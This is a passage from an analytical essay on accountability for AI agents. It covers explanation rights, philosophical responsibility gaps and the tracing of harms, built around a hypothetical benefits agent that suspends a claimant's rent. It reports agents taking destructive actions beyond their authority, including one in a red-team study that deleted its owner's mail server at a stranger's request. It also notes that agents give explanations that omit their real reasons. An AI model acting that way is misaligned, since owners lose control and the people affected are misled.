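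In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, threw out most of the teachers' claims, including the argument that the scores were too irrational to use in decisions about their jobs. But he allowed the due process claim to go to trial, because the teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. A clerical or coding error could cost someone a job. Even a known error was hard to correct, since recalculating one teacher's score might change everyone else's.

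The district settled before trial in October 2017. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as nobody could verify them, and it paid the teachers' legal fees.

The teachers succeeded where CK had got stuck because of what the district stood to lose. Judge Smith thought that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores. This avoided a long argument about how much SAS had to reveal. The test also became whether teachers could verify their scores, so a well-written description of the method would not have saved the policy. But this protection applies only against public bodies, and only when they threaten something the law recognises as liberty or property.

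### Are the reasons accurate, and does anyone use them?

There is very little evidence on how often the explanations these laws require are accurate, how many people use them or how many decisions change as a result, even though credit notices have existed for some fifty years. CK's experience shows that a company can send false information, but this came to light only because she kept litigating and a court looked into it. One case is not enough to tell how common the problem is.

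Some related evidence comes from the credit reports that US lenders use. In a 2012 study for Congress, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people check their reports with expert help. About a quarter identified a potentially important error, and about a fifth obtained a correction after disputing one. So people can get mistakes corrected when they see the underlying record and know what to look for. However, the study did not examine refusal notices, and few rejected applicants have expert help.

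Agents built on language models could make the reasons organisations give less accurate. The models' explanations often omit factors that influenced their output, so an organisation that copies an agent's stated reason into a notice may mislead the recipient without any employee lying. Both the Court of Justice and the commentary on Regulation B require the actual reasons, so an organisation that has only the agent's explanation cannot know whether it is complying.

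### Explaining afterwards or justifying beforehand

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, treat explanation as one tool among several, and a costly one. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would also see fewer patients. They therefore ask when people are entitled to an explanation, and find three conditions in existing social and legal practice:

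- The decision affects someone other than the person who made it.
- Knowing about an error would be of some use, usually because someone could compensate for it or prevent the next one.
- There is some reason to think that an error has occurred or will occur.

The suspended rent payment easily meets the first two conditions. The third is awkward because people may need an explanation before they can suspect an error. The claimant, for example, would need one to suspect an error involving the address flag.

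Doshi-Velez and colleagues partly allow for this. They accept that distrust of a decision-maker can be reason enough, for example when it could benefit from deciding badly. They also describe how US courts sometimes require an employer or landlord to explain itself once statistics show that its decisions disproportionately exclude people of one race or sex. A claimants' group with figures for the whole city could use this approach against the address flag. Some rules make reasons irrelevant. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer pays for a defective product however sensible its design decisions seemed.

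Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale were more sceptical in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They doubted that the GDPR gave people a clear right to an explanation, and thought such a right would not help most people anyway. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law relies on individuals who lack the time, money and expertise to challenge a system. They put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as certification by outside bodies and assessments of a system's likely effects before anyone uses it.

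The Court of Justice has since answered their legal doubt, but CK's case supports the practical one. She won an order from a regulator and a final judgment from a court, and still had no explanation. Very few people would go through all that over a €10 phone contract. But her persistence produced a ruling that binds courts across the EU, and it exposed a contradiction that no regulator seems to have been looking for. Individual rights can produce test cases even if they are a poor remedy for most people.

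In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose that firms should have to justify a high-risk system before using it. The system would be unlawful until its developer had shown a public authority that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The authority would publish the justification or a summary. The scheme could start with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, and licence fees could help pay for the regulators.

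Malgieri and Pasquale argue that penalties after the event often come too late or are too small, so companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. Bans can hurt the people they are meant to protect. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, some users who had come to depend on it were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but that it should not have had to choose between two harms.

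A licence has an advantage over an explanation as a means of accountability, because the firm must satisfy a forum that can refuse it permission to sell the system. If Houston's school district had needed to show that it could correct individual scores, it might never have used them. But a licensing authority would have to run its own tests, because otherwise it would only be reading persuasive documents. It would also judge the system as a whole. An agent that deserved its licence could still confuse two women with the same name, so the claimant would need a way to contest the decision in her own case. Malgieri and Pasquale accept this, and intend licences to work alongside audits and lawsuits.

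Some US states now require a weaker form of advance justification from the developers of the most powerful, or "frontier", AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. None of these laws requires developers to obtain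 a licence. They are mainly about catastrophic risks, and they give a person who has lost a benefit no right to an explanation.

### The suspended payment under the GDPR

If the benefits office were in an EU country, the GDPR would give the claimant her strongest legal claim. It already applies, it requires the office to give the actual reasons, and regulators and courts can enforce it. She would send her request to the office because it decides how to use her data.

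The office would have to tell her which data it used and how they led to the suspension. If the agent relied on the address flag, a reply that mentioned only payroll records would break the law, even if the caseworker had copied it from the agent in good faith. Asking the agent why it acted is therefore not enough, and the office would also need logs of what the agent looked up and probably tests on similar files. It should have arranged for both when it bought the system.

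The payroll record contains another woman's data, so the office might be right not to send the claimant a copy. But under the ruling in CK's case, it could not use this as a reason to tell her nothing. It would have to give the record to the data protection authority or a court, where someone would probably notice that the date of birth was wrong. A sensible office would check the date as soon as her request arrived.

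The office could also argue that the caseworker made the decision. If she approved nearly everything the agent proposed, the SCHUFA ruling would help the claimant. If she had really considered the file, the claimant might have to rely on Article 86. The office might not have to comply with that article until August 2030 if it had started using the agent before December 2027.

Even a full explanation would not guarantee that anyone reconsidered the suspension. The GDPR expressly guarantees the right to have a person intervene, and to contest the decision, when an automated decision rests on a contract or on consent. But a benefits office would normally rely on a national law that authorises automated decisions, which must contain "suitable measures" to protect people. How easily the claimant could get someone to check the record would depend on those measures.

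She would also be short of time. The office has a month to answer her request and can take up to two more months if the matter is complex, but her rent is due in six days. The right of access doesn't oblige the office to resume her payments while she waits.

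## If the AI cannot answer for a harm, does anyone?

A law that requires reasons specifies which organisation must give them, but this does not show that anyone in the organisation deserves blame when an AI system does harm. Some philosophers have argued for more than twenty years that in certain cases nobody deserves blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias ties responsibility to control, using a candle as a simple example. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire, because people know what a candle normally does and can use it safely. If the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible, because the user couldn't have guarded against that.

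Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. In one of his examples, the elevators in an office tower adapt to the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. Nobody gave the elevators a wrong command. The manufacturer can truthfully say that the elevators have changed their own settings since they were installed, and that any machine that learns by trial and error will make some errors.

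Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and what it has learned since may have influenced its behavior more than their code did. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who is too young to be responsible for his actions but whose commander does not fully control them.

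The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A party is responsible for a harm only if it had enough control over what caused the harm and could foresee it.
2. No person has enough control over, or foresight of, some of the things that a learning system does.
3. The system is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning systems cause.

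This leaves a gap only if somebody ought to be responsible. Sparrow thinks somebody must be responsible for deaths in war, because the relatives of the dead have a right to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its morals and laws.

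The argument also applies to agents built on language models. Many of them, unlike the elevators, do not keep adjusting while in use, but their developers still cannot predict how a model will handle every file.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the idea that there is nobody to punish when a machine causes harm. But current agents have nothing that punishment could take away. Sparrow adds that a machine that could really suffer would defeat the purpose of using machines in war, since people would have to care about its destruction as they do about a soldier's death. The premises about control and foresight are easier to dispute.

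### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that this argument is only about blame. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can be missing when people use AI.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
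| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own conduct to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an AI system |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public decision to a forum | A state uses a contractor's software to allocate benefits, and the contractor can't or won't say why it went wrong |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise and carry out their duty to prevent harm | A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy is not her job |

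What they call moral accountability is close to answerability, while public accountability is the relation between actor and forum that Bovens described.

Closing one gap does not necessarily close another. If the benefits office bought its agent without testing it, the office is plainly to blame for the claimant's suspended rent payment, but it may still be unable to tell her why the agent suspended it. Or the office might explain the suspension in full and show that everyone had taken reasonable care, which would leave no one to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also observe that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability long before machine learning.

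### Is it enough to know the risk?

People can be responsible for things they could not control at the time. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer during the seizure but knew that one might happen and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, the paper holds a commander responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon that kills civilians. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that the commander may not control the harm but does control the risk of it, as Oimann and Tollon summarise in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*.

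The disagreement is largely about what a person has to foresee to be responsible for a harm. Matthias thought statistics were no help, because knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best does not guarantee that a particular elevator won't make a mistake. His critics think it is enough to foresee the kind of harm that might happen. Ordinary moral judgement supports them, since someone who throws a bottle off a balcony is to blame for an injury even without knowing whom the bottle would hit. Even Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without proper warnings.

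But the bottle-thrower had no good reason to take the risk. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a harder case. A radiologist believes a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his rates it benign with high confidence. He has perhaps disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

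The radiologist knew the system could be wrong, but also that he was more likely to be wrong himself. If using it was the best choice available, it is hard to call that a fault. On the account in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, being responsible only makes someone a candidate for punishment, which need not follow. That is little comfort to a doctor who followed the evidence. The chapter also concedes that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

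Deploying an uncontrollable system is a fault when the risk is unreasonable, which it is in many cases. The benefits office, for example, should have known that two women can have the same name, even if nobody could have predicted which two the agent would confuse.

### A gap in control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that if everyone took proper care, the harm was an accident and no one should be blamed. Otherwise, the designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who failed to prevent it are indirectly to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, compare indirect blame to the blame people bear for what they do when drunk, since they could have stayed sober even if they had no control by then.

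They think the real problem is a "control gap", the difference between the control a machine exercises and the control it ought to have, or at least imitate, to respond properly to moral considerations. Such a gap exposes people to unacceptable risks, so there is a duty to close it. One way would be to build machines that are moral agents. People could also keep meaningful control over machines, engineer them to be safer or use social controls.

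This is useful because it focuses on what people should do before anyone gets hurt. An agent that can stop a claimant's rent money without checking her identity has a control gap, even if it has never mistaken one claimant for another.

The view is less helpful once a harm has happened. It divides harms into accidents and faults, but a company has an incentive to call its failures accidents. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a related complaint about people who play down responsibility gaps. They say nobody has settled how much care is reasonable in building and using AI. To find out whether a harm was an accident, someone has to question the people involved, and those people have to answer.

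### Many hands, or one organisation

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap reduces to one of two older problems. Those who look for responsible individuals face the problem of many hands, in which many people each contributed a little to the outcome. Those who give up on individuals have to accept that collective agents, such as companies, can be responsible.

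The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another person had not checked them, and the ship was poorly designed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the disaster as an example of the problem of many hands, where several people are responsible but it is hard to say how much each is. It distinguishes this from a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible.

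If this distinction is right, the apparent gap can be treated as a problem of many hands only where at least some of the people involved did something wrong. If they all took reasonable care, none of them is to blame, and the organisation may be the better candidate. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe an argument by the philosopher David Copp, who imagines a wrong for which every member of an organisation has an excuse or a justification. He finds it implausible that nobody is to blame, so he concludes that the organisation itself must be.

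The benefits office could be such a case. One department buys the agent, another connects it to the payroll records, and a third trains the caseworkers. All three do their jobs properly, but nobody is assigned to check identities. The office can be at fault for dividing the work this way even if no employee is. But Copp's conclusion depends on the assumption that somebody must be to blame, which is not always true.

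In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by arguing that the military chain of command distributes responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. Matthias later emphasised the power of companies, saying in The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Accepting the gap

Others admit that gaps exist but think society should sometimes live with them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise a 2016 version of this view by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse although nobody is to blame, and people accept this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would similarly accept AI if it reduced the total risk, minimised the risk to each person, and failed as rarely as is technically feasible.

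Lang and colleagues disagree with relying on such standards, which they compare to quality control in a factory, where a buyer might accept a batch with 2.5% defective parts. Under this approach, a system that diagnosed cancer correctly 97.5% of the time might count as good enough. Like Christian List, they think that whether people may use the technology at all depends partly on whether people can fill the gaps.

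*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that people can often get what they want from blame in other ways. A programmer can repair a biased recruitment system without anyone being a candidate for punishment, and mourners can honour a dead soldier at a funeral without identifying a culprit. Both points are true, but relatives do not learn from a funeral why the soldier died, nor does a rejected applicant learn from a repair what happened to her application.

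If the benefits agent makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did, the office has a good reason to use it, but that doesn't justify ignoring a claimant when the agent makes a mistake about her. The office saves money on every case, including hers, while she is harmed by the error.

### The lorry driver

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, starts with what people owe to those they have harmed, instead of with blame. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

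- The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
- The person had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

He calls this strict moral answerability because it does not require fault. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver was careful and could not have foreseen the accident, but he is answerable because he caused it and drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people.

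The child's parents can therefore demand an answer from him. He should tell them what happened from his point of view, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it. If he was clearly not at fault, a short answer is enough. He owes them an answer even if they already know all the facts, because they may need to hear it from him.

Kiener builds his argument on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something remains after a person fails to do it. A father who fails to take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver cannot undo the accident, so Kiener asks what the next best thing would be. Answering the parents treats them as people with a right to make demands. It also avoids the disrespect and further hurt the driver would cause by dismissing the accident as bad luck that has nothing to do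 with him.

Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but admits that the argument is not conclusive. Someone could agree that the driver should speak to the parents and still deny that he is responsible for the death.

Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable for hitting the child, because he ties answerability to a person's judgement. In his view, a harm reflects someone's judgement if they still endorse their reason for the action afterwards, or if it makes sense for them to review how they decided and change something to prevent similar incidents. The driver had no reason for hitting the child, and since he did nothing wrong, he has nothing to change.

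Kiener's account is vulnerable to this objection because he defines answering as giving reasons that justify one's conduct. The driver can justify the way he drove, but not the child's death. The rest of what he owes the parents is acknowledgement and reassurance, which matter a great deal but are not reasons.

The dispute may matter less for AI than for the lorry driver. After an AI agent causes harm, the people who built or deployed it can usually look back at their decisions and find something to change. Railway, for example, changed its interface after the PocketOS deletion. If such hindsight is enough, people like Railway's engineers would be answerable on Shoemaker's view too.

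### The self-driving lorry

If the lorry drives itself, there is no driver for the parents to ask. Kiener looks instead at everyone who helped to make or use it. Engineers wrote its software, testers simulated unusual conditions, compliance officers checked it against the rules, designers chose which warnings it would show, and a user was supposed to stay alert. All of them had a duty to guard against accidents, and each also had duties specific to their role. Engineers should build in fail-safes, for instance, and users should operate the vehicle within its limits.

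They also need to have contributed to the accident. Kiener considers several possibilities using two characters, neither of whom is at fault: Carol, who develops a self-driving vehicle's software, and Dan, who owns or operates the vehicle.

| How the crash happens | Who is answerable |
|---|---|
| An anomaly in Carol's system and Dan's settings both make the vehicle accelerate, and either would have been enough to cause the crash | Carol and Dan |
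| Dan's settings make the vehicle speed up; if they hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have | Dan |
| Carol's software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up, and Dan's fuel-saving tyres can't grip well enough; neither would have caused the crash alone | Carol and Dan |

When Carol and Dan are both answerable, neither one's responsibility reduces the other's. Someone who contributed very little may have a weaker duty to answer, and it may make sense to question others first. But even a small contribution is enough to make a person answerable.

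Matthias found nobody responsible, but Kiener finds what he calls "responsibility abundance" because he does not require people to have controlled or foreseen the particular accident. Almost everyone who worked on a system had some duty to make it safe, and many of them will have contributed to what it did.

This does not show that anyone deserves blame. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. The movements of the planets leave no gap, because nobody thinks anyone should be responsible for them. He asks why blame is also needed if everyone involved in a harm answers for it properly. He still thinks blame is appropriate when their answers reveal that someone was at fault.

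Oimann and Tollon offer one explanation for why such disputes rarely end. Some philosophers think responsibility depends on a person's capacities, such as control, while others think it depends on how people hold one another responsible. Oimann and Tollon found no one in the second group who believed in responsibility gaps. That group sees AI more as a reason to adapt those practices than as proof that no one is responsible.

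### Too many people to ask

Kiener acknowledges that having so many answerable people creates a dilemma. Questioning all of them is not feasible, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

The benefits claimant could write to the caseworker, the manager who bought the agent, the software company's engineers and testers, and whoever maintains the payroll records. They might all reply honestly that they had done their best, and she would still have no money for rent.

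An earlier proposal by Kiener may help with this dilemma. He argued that a suitably placed person can become answerable for harm done by an AI system simply by declaring themselves answerable, even after the harm has happened, just as people can give permission for something simply by consenting to it. The philosopher David Enoch similarly thinks that the lorry driver is not responsible straight after the accident but can and should take responsibility.

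With strict answerability, many people are already answerable before anyone steps forward. A declaration therefore does not have to create responsibility out of nothing, which critics might object is impossible. The person who steps forward gives others permission to single them out, so that doing so is no longer unjust. If the head of the software company told the claimant to bring her questions to him, it would not be unfair of her to do so. Kiener does not think that a declaration can also make someone deserve blame, because blame requires fault.

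Lang and colleagues suggest something similar for medicine, but with responsibility shared among clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies. Each would voluntarily accept some responsibility for harm that was not strictly their fault, so the radiologist in the case of the misdiagnosed tumour would not have to face the family alone.

These proposals rely on volunteers, and the people with the most to explain may be the least willing. A company could put forward someone who is good at apologising but can't change anything. Replit's chief executive was much better placed to answer for what its agent deleted, because his company could change the product. An office could name someone with the power to make changes before it started using an agent. If a rule required this, the arrangement wouldn't depend on goodwill, but answering for the harm would no longer be the free act that Kiener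 has in mind.

### Is an answer without blame enough?

The parents of the child whom the lorry driver hit may have to accept that he is not to blame. He was careful, so blaming him would be unfair, however angry they are. But to the relatives of Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, polite assurances that everybody had followed the procedures would seem grossly inadequate.

John Danaher calls this problem a "retribution gap", as Oimann and Tollon explain. People want to find someone who deserves punishment for a harm, but nobody does. Steven Kraaijeveld replies that wanting to punish someone doesn't show who deserves it. He is right, and a person who steps forward to answer could easily become a scapegoat. But the victims' feelings still matter. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* therefore examines how victims can make sense of what happened to them.

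Answers are most valuable when it is still unclear whether anyone was at fault. The claimant does not know whether the office was careless or unlucky, and she will find out only if the people involved tell her what they did. Nobody has to assign blame before then, but she still has to pay her rent. The law can settle separately whether somebody must pay for the mistake, without blaming anyone.

Answerability also falls short of accountability. The parents have a moral right to an answer, but Kiener's theory gives them no way to get one from a driver who refuses to speak.

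### What could the AI's own reason add?

If responsibility requires foresight, a reason is most useful before the agent acts. If the benefits agent had to announce each suspension and the reason for it a day in advance, the office could no longer say that it had no way of knowing what the agent would do. But if the agent cited a payroll mismatch when it had really relied on an address flag, a caseworker who approved the suspension because of that unfaithful reason would have a good excuse.

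Reasons can also show that an organisation should have known about a risk. If forty earlier letters had cited payroll records that turned out to belong to other people, the office could hardly call the next case an accident. For Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, the pattern would indicate a control gap that somebody should already have closed. If the problem is one of many hands, investigators could start with whoever connected the agent to the payroll records mentioned in a letter, though they would need better evidence than the letter itself. Those who accept some gaps for the sake of the benefits could use the reasons, if they were true, to find faults and keep the error rate low.

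On Kiener's view, the agent's reason cannot replace anyone's answer. He contrasts an answerable person with an eyewitness, who only reports what happened. At best, the agent's letter is like an eyewitness report, and language models' explanations often omit what influenced their outputs. The caseworker, her manager and the software company would still have to tell the claimant why they thought it was right to let an agent stop people's rent money, and what they had done to prevent such mistakes.

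## How can a harmful action be traced to particular people?

The claimant's rent money stopped because of a series of decisions by people in several organisations, most of whom have never heard of her. Many of them may owe her an answer, but the agent's letter names only the benefits office, and she can't question any of them until somebody identifies them.

### From the training data to the unpaid rent

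Suppose the agent matched payroll records to claimants by name alone. An investigator working backwards from the unpaid rent would start with the payment system, the tool that carried out the agent's command. The agent had issued that command after treating two women's records as one woman's. The caseworker, its user, had given it the file and approved the suspension. The office, its deployer, had connected it to the payroll records and written its standing instructions. The software company had built the agent on a language model, perhaps after training the model further on its own examples. Another company had trained the original model on text that many people had written for other purposes.

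The difficulty of tracing a harmful action to particular people is called the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI agents. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) describes the failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which took off on 4 June 1996. After 37 seconds, software crashed because it tried to fit a number into a format too small for it. The backup ran the same software as the main copy, so both failed. The guidance system then treated bad data as a real change of course and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered away, lost its boosters and destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million.

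The rocket needed that software only on the ground. Engineers had left it running after liftoff in case of a short launch delay, and the board of inquiry found that nobody had fully analysed or understood this decision. The programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers were all partly responsible. Many of them could have exposed the fault, but each group concentrated on its own part of the project, and no individual had to answer for the loss.

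Kroll doesn't think that involving many people must always leave no one responsible. An organisation can decide in advance that a particular leader answers for the whole project. Outsiders can also hold the organisation to account and let it work out who did what, and the European Space Agency did change its engineering practices after the accident. The claimant could likewise hold the benefits office to account, since she doesn't need to know which programmer was at fault to get her rent paid. But the office still has to find out which step to fix and who should have noticed the fault.

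### Cause, control and duty

Being responsible for a harm can mean causing it, having a duty, being liable or being morally responsible. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these senses and sets conditions for each. An investigator can use this framework to ask which step caused the harm, who controlled that step, and who had a duty regarding it.

They suggest a test from tort law for identifying causes. A step is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The name matching passes this test because, together with the shared name, the agent's power to suspend payments and the caseworker's approval, it was enough to stop the rent money, and the other three would not have been enough without it.

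The test also works when a harm had two causes, each sufficient without the other. Suppose the agent would have suspended the payment anyway because of the address flag. An investigator who asked only whether the payment would have continued without the name matching would answer no and overlook the name matching, which still counts as a cause under the tort law test.

Many things pass this test, including the decision of the other woman's parents to give her that name. Porter and colleagues therefore treat causing a harm as necessary for blame and liability but never sufficient. They mention that NHS England advises people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because staff associate it with blame. This advice seems unfortunate, since investigators who can't discuss causes will have trouble preventing the next incident.

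Control means a person could have chosen otherwise in practice. A caseworker who sees only the agent's summary controls whether she approves it, but not how the agent matches records. Duties mostly come with a person's role. Porter and colleagues say such a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available and compatible with the person's other duties. If the office wrote "check every identity" into the caseworker's job description but gave her no access to dates of birth, she could not perform that duty.

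The three questions can have different answers even when it is clear whose agent did the damage. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break AI agents that had email accounts and could run commands on their own servers. One agent deleted its owner's entire mail server to protect a secret, at the request of someone else and without the owner's knowledge.

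Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set up access controls, the developers whose software gave the agent unrestricted access, or the company that trained the model. They leave the question open. The request and the agent's command both clearly caused the deletion, while the owner, the developers and the model's provider each controlled something that might have prevented it. But studying the deletion more closely cannot settle whether the owner should have set up access controls, or whether the developers should have supplied the software with controls already on, because those are questions about duty.

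### Three parties who could have prevented it

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, define responsibility for a harm by who could have prevented it. In their model, each party acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier parties did. A party is responsible for a bad outcome if it could have guaranteed a better one, whatever the later parties did. The arrangement has a responsibility gap if a bad outcome can occur with nobody responsible, and diffusion if two or more parties can be responsible for the same outcome.

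In the claimant's case, the software company acts first, then the office, then the caseworker. Whether there is a gap in responsibility or a diffusion of it depends on how the safeguards work together.

| Safeguards | What went wrong | Who could have guaranteed prevention? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company can build in a compulsory identity check, the office can add its own, and the caseworker can refuse the suspension; any one is enough | None of them acted | All three | Diffusion |
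| The company must build a check and the office must switch it on; the caseworker has no say | The company never built it | Nobody | Gap |
| The same as in the row above | The company built it, but the office left it off | The office | One responsible party |

The middle row has a surprising gap. Even if the company had provided the check, it could not have guaranteed that the payment would continue, because the office might have left the check switched off, and without the company providing it, the office had no check to switch on.

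Jiang and Naumov give the example of death row prisoners, who in many US states receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses and the prisoner later proves to have been innocent, neither party is responsible by Jiang and Naumov's definition, because the board could not have forced the governor to agree and the governor could not overrule the board. Yet most people would surely blame a board that had ignored good evidence. Jiang and Naumov also acknowledge the view that each party that refuses is responsible, because its refusal is enough to ensure the execution.

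A formal gap therefore means only that no single party could have guaranteed a better result. The software company in the middle row may still be seriously at fault for not doing its part. Philosophical disputes over responsibility gaps, by contrast, are about cases in which nobody is to blame.

Diffusion is the opposite problem. All three parties in the top row could have protected the claimant, and each can blame the other two. Jiang and Naumov link this to the "bystander effect", in which several people see something going wrong and each leaves it to the others to act.

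Changing the order of decisions can sometimes remove both problems. In another example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour. If all three choose at the same time, their costumes may clash even though none of them could have prevented it. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a clash. The definition doesn't consider whether it was Ann's job to look at what the others were wearing.

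Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking an arrangement for gaps or diffusion is, in general, computationally very hard. An arrangement of three parties can be checked with a small table, but a large company with many interacting safeguards could not expect a quick method that always works.

### Can some responsibility belong to nobody?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further. They prove that in some groups of people and AI agents, no division of responsibility can meet four conditions that they consider minimal:

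- **Attributability.** Only those who had a causal effect on an outcome bear any responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability.** A member's share cannot exceed the probability of that type of outcome, given what the member did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one member's share is more than trivial.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop, in which people and AI agents keep responding to one another. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent does something its human supervisor would not approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They call the lowest autonomy score in the loop $\Lambda$.

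In their model, no member of the loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above $1-\Lambda$, so no member's share can be larger than that. In a loop of $n$ members, the shares add up to at most $n(1-\Lambda)$. They need to add up to 1, which is impossible if

$$\Lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. In one example, a group of traders and trading agents has an autonomy of 0.621, so their shares of responsibility can add up to as much as 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which is enough to cover all of it. When Tibebu and Shemtaga raise the autonomy to 0.700, the maximum falls to 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. They argue that audits and explanations cannot fix this unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

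This does not fit real deployments well, because none of Tibebu and Shemtaga's three main examples crosses the threshold. The hospital system is far below it, at 0.175. The government office has no loop, since officials review what the AI systems produce and the systems do not respond within the same round of decisions. Only the imagined future version of the trading group crosses the threshold. They also tested 3,000 computer-generated groups, but they say this checks the model's internal consistency. Nobody has yet used the model to measure the autonomy of working agents.

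The conditions are a bigger problem. Suppose a drunk driver has a one in a hundred chance of crashing on the way home, and crashes. Under the foreseeability condition, the driver can bear at most 1% of the responsibility. If no one else is involved, nobody is responsible for the other 99%, even though the case involves no AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such results below their threshold only by assuming that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1.

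The model also takes each agent's behaviour as given. A company that designed an agent but plays no part in the loop therefore counts as having no effect on the outcome, so the claimant's software company would bear no responsibility. AI agents, however, can bear a share. Two of the three members of the hospital loop are AI systems, so a division could satisfy all four conditions and still assign much of the responsibility to software that cannot be held accountable.

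It is also unclear why shares should add up to 100%, since two parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm, as in Kiener's cases. Tibebu and Shemtaga recognise that courts sometimes hold several defendants collectively liable for an indivisible harm, and want to develop a theory of shared accountability along those lines.

Their advice about feedback is still sensible. If the benefits agent adjusts its proposals whenever the caseworker refuses one, it is harder to tell whose judgement led to a suspension. The office can avoid this by preventing the agent from adapting to her responses while she is still deciding.

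### What records can establish

Kroll argues that accountability depends on records of how a system operated and how people created it. The Ariane investigators needed a record of the flight to learn that the software had crashed, and a record of the design to learn why it had still been running.

Four means of tracing would each tell an investigator something different about the suspended rent payment:

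| Means of tracing | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Activity log | The agent opened another woman's payroll record at a certain time |
| Agent identifier | Which agent stopped the payment, and who registered it |
| Signed record of delegation | Who allowed the agent to stop payments, and within what limits |
| Causal reconstruction | Whether the payment would have continued if one step had been different |

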